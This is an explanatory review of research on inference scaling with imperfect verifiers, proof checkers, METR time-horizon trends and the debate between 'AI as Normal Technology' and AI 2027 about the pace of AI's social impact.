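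The ICLR version adds a hypothesis about training. Developers often build training data for reasoning models by generating many answers and keeping those that pass a check. If the check is imperfect, some wrong answers will pass, and Stroebl's team suggests that a weak model might then be unable to produce good enough data to train a competitive one. The team did not test this by training models. Their definition of inference scaling also excludes the training behind models such as OpenAI's o1, so the ceiling is not a limit on reasoning models in general.

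### What happens when the verifier can change

Unit tests give a plain pass or fail, but many verifiers give a score, and the user chooses how high a score to demand. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out what this does to the ceiling. For a single question, let π be the model's accuracy with one attempt, T the share of correct answers that pass and F the share of wrong answers that pass. The accuracy of resampling is then

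Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

For the hard tasks above, π is 0.13, T is 1 and F is 0.25, which gives the same 37%. A stricter threshold lowers both T and F, and requires more attempts because fewer answers pass. Accuracy improves if F falls by a larger proportion than T. If correct answers were 20 times as likely to pass as wrong ones, instead of 4 times, accuracy on these tasks would be 75%. Accuracy reaches 100% only if some threshold passes some correct answers and no wrong ones.

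The ceiling remains, but its height depends on how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones among those it scores highest. The paper's name refers to the ROC curve, which plots T against F for every threshold. The researchers tested the formula on school and competition mathematics, using small language models to produce answers and other models to score them, and the predictions were close. They also proved that the final level can't be extrapolated from early gains, because two verifiers can perform equally well for the first few attempts and then diverge.

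Dorner and colleagues also give the training hypothesis some theoretical support. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, where a model earns a reward for each answer that passes, the best possible model gives the same answers as resampling. The same ceiling might therefore apply to training against a fixed verifier. But the result only covers the ideal solution for one question at a time, not what a model might learn from one question that helps with another.

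Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, present the most serious challenge to a broad reading of the Princeton result. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and check each answer 50 times by rewriting it as a formal argument and looking for errors. When the top scores were close and the answers differed, the model compared them in pairs. On 15 questions from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, this raised the number solved from 1 to 8. Majority voting solved 4, and o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, solved 7 with one attempt. The cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, checking its own answers, solved 5, more than the stronger Pro solved with one attempt.

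On one question, only one of the 200 answers was correct, while 124 gave the same wrong number. The checking still identified the correct answer, giving it an average score of 98%, compared with 76% for the best-scoring wrong answer and 36% for the common wrong one. A rule that accepted the first answer to pass a single check would probably have stopped at a wrong one.

These results are consistent with the inequality because Zhao and colleagues changed the verifier. They made it more accurate by averaging many checks and comparing answers with one another, and they were still seeing gains at the largest scale they tried. More computation can therefore take a weak model past a stronger one even with an imperfect verifier. The phrase "regardless of compute budget" in the Princeton abstract is true only of computation spent on more attempts with the same verifier.

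The evidence for self-checking also has limits. The AIME results cover only 15 questions, and each score came from a single run. The full procedure would have cost about $650 per question, though discarding poor answers early cut this to about $200, and using Flash as the checker cut it to $12. Models were also poor at checking without careful instructions. On difficult cases that Zhao's team compiled, GPT-4o recognized wrong answers only 31% of the time.

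A verifier can also do harm by rejecting good work. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied systems that score partial solutions after every step and continue only the most promising. With one finished solution per problem, these systems beat plain sampling, by more than 20 percentage points in one comparison on school mathematics. With 32 solutions, they trailed by about 5 points, and often by 20 points or more on harder problems. In roughly 80% to 90% of the failures, the scoring model had discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

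Stroebl's ceiling doesn't depend on this mistake. A step-by-step search may never return to a path it has dropped, whereas simple resampling can try again. Yu and colleagues also measured coverage, meaning whether at least one of the 32 solutions was correct, rather than the accuracy of a chosen answer. Their result therefore doesn't show that plain sampling escapes the ceiling, since somebody still has to find the correct solution.

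### Proof checkers as the exception

Stroebl and colleagues note that their ceiling disappears with a proof checker such as Lean. No incorrect proof passes the checker, so F in Dorner's formula is zero, and false positives don't accumulate as a weak model keeps trying. The model may still need an impossible number of attempts, and it can't succeed if it never produces a valid proof.

Mathematicians and AI developers have since used such checkers on a very large scale. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Over 24 days, the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

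*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a project that followed the existing human proof. The team gave the agents a plan of that proof at the start, so this was not a case of a weak model guessing until something passed. The checker made the result trustworthy even though it was too long for any person to review line by line. The work also exposed a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems, and the team had to take another route.

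Even here, the guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean, so people still have to check that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend. Most software has no complete formal specification to check against.

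## Do these findings support the case for gradual progress?

Stroebl's findings support part of the case. They are good evidence that benchmark scores can mislead and that retrying has limits. But the claim that AI will take decades to change society rests mainly on the history of earlier technologies, which his papers don't cover. The main critics dispute that claim rather than his findings.

### Stroebl's essay on whether progress was slowing

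Stroebl joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing one essay about the general pace of AI progress, *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024). News outlets had just reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models. Many people in the industry concluded that model scaling, which means training larger models on more data, had run its course and that inference scaling would replace it. The three authors made four claims:

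- It was too early to declare model scaling dead. Companies had reportedly trained larger models without releasing them, but the cause could have been a technical fault and not a real limit. Some ideas, such as training on YouTube videos, might not have been tried.
- Industry leaders are poor guides to the future of AI. Their inside knowledge puts them a few months ahead at most, and they have a commercial interest in what they predict.
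- Inference scaling was real and could bring rapid gains in the short term, but the gains would be unpredictable and would differ between fields.
- Better capabilities have only a weak link to social and economic effects, because product development and adoption are the bottlenecks.

So they did not predict a slowdown. They wrote that it was "impossible to predict whether progress in AI capabilities will slow down".

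The resampling result supports the third claim. Narayanan and colleagues admit they once hoped that retrying would keep improving results over many orders of magnitude. They now report that if the verifier is slightly imperfect, performance on coding tasks often "maxes out and actually starts to decrease after about 10 attempts".

That sentence omits the condition that performance falls only if accepted wrong answers are penalized. Someone who read only the essay could conclude that a model solves fewer problems if it keeps trying, but Stroebl's team did not find this.

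The essay also questions whether generating millions of tokens would ever help with a real problem. It has helped in mathematics, at least, as Axiom's vast computer-checked proof showed in 2026. The three authors expected inference scaling to work best on this kind of task.

### How the forecasts turned out

The essay's forecast about agents held up well. In late 2024, reasoning models were worse than ordinary ones at running agents, as the early CORE-Bench results showed. Narayanan and colleagues suggested this was because developers had designed their agents around prompts for ordinary models, and because companies did not seem to have trained reasoning models with feedback from running code or searching the web. Both problems looked fairly easy to fix, and the authors thought fixing them could bring significant new abilities.

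A year later, an agent solved CORE-Bench, but much of the final jump in score came from a better scaffold. More reasoning did not reliably help agents in the group's 2025 leaderboard tests.

The forecast of uneven gains also looks right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields easy to use for reinforcement learning. Epoch cautioned that progress on tasks without easy checks may not have sped up similarly.

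METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since tested some of those tasks. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the models' weak results did not surprise him.

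The forecast that gains from inference scaling would be "unpredictable" was weaker. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. It has grown very steadily. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The trend combines gains from training and inference, so it doesn't directly contradict a forecast about inference scaling alone. But it would have surprised a reader who expected erratic progress.

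The growth rate is more certain than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If that applied to the newest tasks, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

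### From long tasks to finished products

A time horizon is the length of task an AI completes successfully half the time, a success rate far below what most unsupervised work requires. The 2024 essay uses the example of an imaginary food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used that 80% level to compare forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap suggests that everyday research work is much harder for AI than tasks with clear instructions and a scoring rule. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the estimates were extrapolated from a separate index of benchmark scores.

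In its 2026 work on open-world evaluations, the Princeton group also moved beyond benchmarks to study how agents handle long, realistic projects. The group accepts that agents can work alone for long periods on some tasks, but it still has doubts about how much people helped them. Google, for example, reported that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. But the company also disclosed that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines, and it did not say how many attempts were needed to write it. Stroebl and Kapoor made the same objection to agent leaderboards in 2024, arguing that nobody can tell what produced a result without knowing its full cost.

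The best test of the forecast that products would lag comes from software, where AI is strongest. In a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

This is what the Princeton group would expect if writing code was never the main bottleneck. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find users. But a 30% rise in releases is substantial for such a new technology, and the figures can't show whether the remaining gap will close in two years or twenty. The 2024 essay's estimate was that it might take a decade or more to build products that make full use of the AI of that time, so nobody can yet say whether that estimate was right.

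### Evaluation data and the history of technology

"AI as Normal Technology", a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, appeared four months after the 2024 essay. It relies on other sources even where Stroebl's papers would have been useful. To show that coding benchmarks overstate real ability, it cites a blog post by the computer scientist Ehud Reiter and three engineers' account of a month with the coding agent Devin. The table lists the main steps of the argument, the support that Narayanan and Kapoor give for each, and what Stroebl's work could add.

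| Step | Support in the essay | What Stroebl's work adds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks overstate usefulness | Bar exam scores; the difficulty of scoring professional work | Direct evidence of shortcuts, hidden costs and missing holdouts |
| Agents that can do a task often can't be left alone with it | Self-driving cars; a 2024 newsletter post | Logs of costly mistakes by agents |
| Computation and cost limit new methods | A brief remark on inference scaling | A measured ceiling on retrying with a fixed, imperfect verifier |
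| Safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes are serious | Epic's sepsis tool; regulation | Nothing direct |
| Organizations take decades to adapt | Electrification of factories | Nothing |

The prediction of decades comes from the last two rows. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect institutions to change slowly even if agents became fully reliable tomorrow. Years of unreliable agents would hurt adoption, but they wouldn't be evidence that firms need decades to reorganize.

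The rows affect one another. For example, a large improvement in reliability would remove one reason for hospitals to be cautious. Agent evaluations could therefore do most to strengthen or weaken the case for gradual progress by measuring reliability. The evidence on reliability comes mainly from the group's 2026 study. When announcing it in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the industry lacked even a good definition of reliability.

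The first row is also less one-sided than it looks. CORE-Bench at first badly underestimated Opus 4.5, and "Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents" (2025), which Stroebl co-wrote, warns that fixed tests can understate what an adversary could achieve. His work therefore supports distrusting benchmark scores in general more than it supports the view that they are too high.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain how better agent tests could help test their thesis. Once agents are capable enough to transform a field, limited capability can't explain any remaining delay, so the claim about social barriers can be tested much more strictly. CORE-Bench could provide a small example because agents can now reproduce many papers' results from the code and data. A fair test would be how quickly journals make such checks routine.

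### Supporters and critics

The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in a post also titled *Is AI progress slowing down?*, called the 2024 essay the "single most insightful essay about AI and LLMs" he had seen in a long time. He highlighted the passages on inference scaling, industry insiders and the capability-reliability gap, but did not mention the resampling result. He was not entirely detached, since the essay quotes his complaint about ChatGPT's confusing rules for running code.

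The philosopher Toby Ord reaches longer timelines through an argument that doesn't depend on faulty verifiers. He argues that reinforcement learning improves models mostly by teaching them to use longer reasoning. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimates that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Companies could afford the early increases because they started with very little reinforcement learning, but further increases would soon multiply the whole cost of training. More progress would then have to come from inference, which users pay for every time they run a model.

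Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies to Ord, not to Stroebl. It argues that the cost of using AI can rise simply because the tasks are larger. Suppose an AI system does a job for $5 that a person would do for $100, and its successor does a $1,000 job for $50. The cost has risen tenfold, but it is still 5% of what a person would charge. Inference scaling, the post argues, becomes a problem only when AI's cost rises as a share of the human cost. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 probably did not involve such a rise, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data. It also says that more computation will probably keep helping with Lean proofs, though with much poorer returns, which fits Stroebl's exception for proof checkers.

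*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares benchmark scores with the number of tokens models used. Scores eventually leveled off in every period examined, though newer models could usually make use of more tokens before that happened. Models trained with more computation scored higher at any given number of tokens. On a set of hard science questions, models with about a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that others reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ by about 14-fold.

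Ord's results support the 2024 essay's warning against dismissing model scaling. They also show diminishing returns from inference, but Stroebl's ceiling doesn't explain these, because it applies to repeated attempts against a verifier and Ord studied longer reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on Ord being right, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly.

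The strongest opposition to that expectation comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The group's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of the essay's theses, none of which is about agent tests or resampling. It argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool. It also argues that the slow progress of self-driving cars may only show that AI learned inefficiently from its data, since teenagers learn to drive in months.

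Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to AI, or using it occasionally, is not the same as depending on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both sides cite surveys that are now old and whose questions differ too much to settle the disagreement.

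*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, concedes more. It accepts that benchmarks can mislead, that reliability lags behind capability and that institutions adapt slowly. It even grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035. But it objects that slow adoption reflects institutions, and that AI may still be unlike any earlier technology because it can take over thinking itself. The 2025 guide had already answered part of this by asking only that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. The two sides still disagree about whether electricity is a fair comparison, which no agent benchmark can settle.

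The two camps agree more about the near future than the titles of their work suggest. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out where Kapoor and Narayanan agree with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They all expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* group thought such failures would probably disappear within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer.

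This agreement covers much of what Stroebl's group has measured, although the Asterisk statement names none of his papers. Both sides predicted high scores alongside unreliable agents for these years, so finding them can't show which side is right. The statement also says that AI will probably not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. That shared expectation already looks too cautious, because in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

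The deeper dispute is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *AI 2027* predicts that this will overcome most other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design can't remove barriers outside the system, such as regulation or the need to learn from real use. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In the joint statement, they say their view will have failed if AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything is developed and deployed within a decade.

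There is some early evidence on this point. In November 2026, a heavily redacted METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. That is a large effect, at a company with few of the barriers that slow hospitals or courts. It is still well short of AI improving itself without people, and the METR tests in which models failed to design a useful evaluation suggest one reason why.
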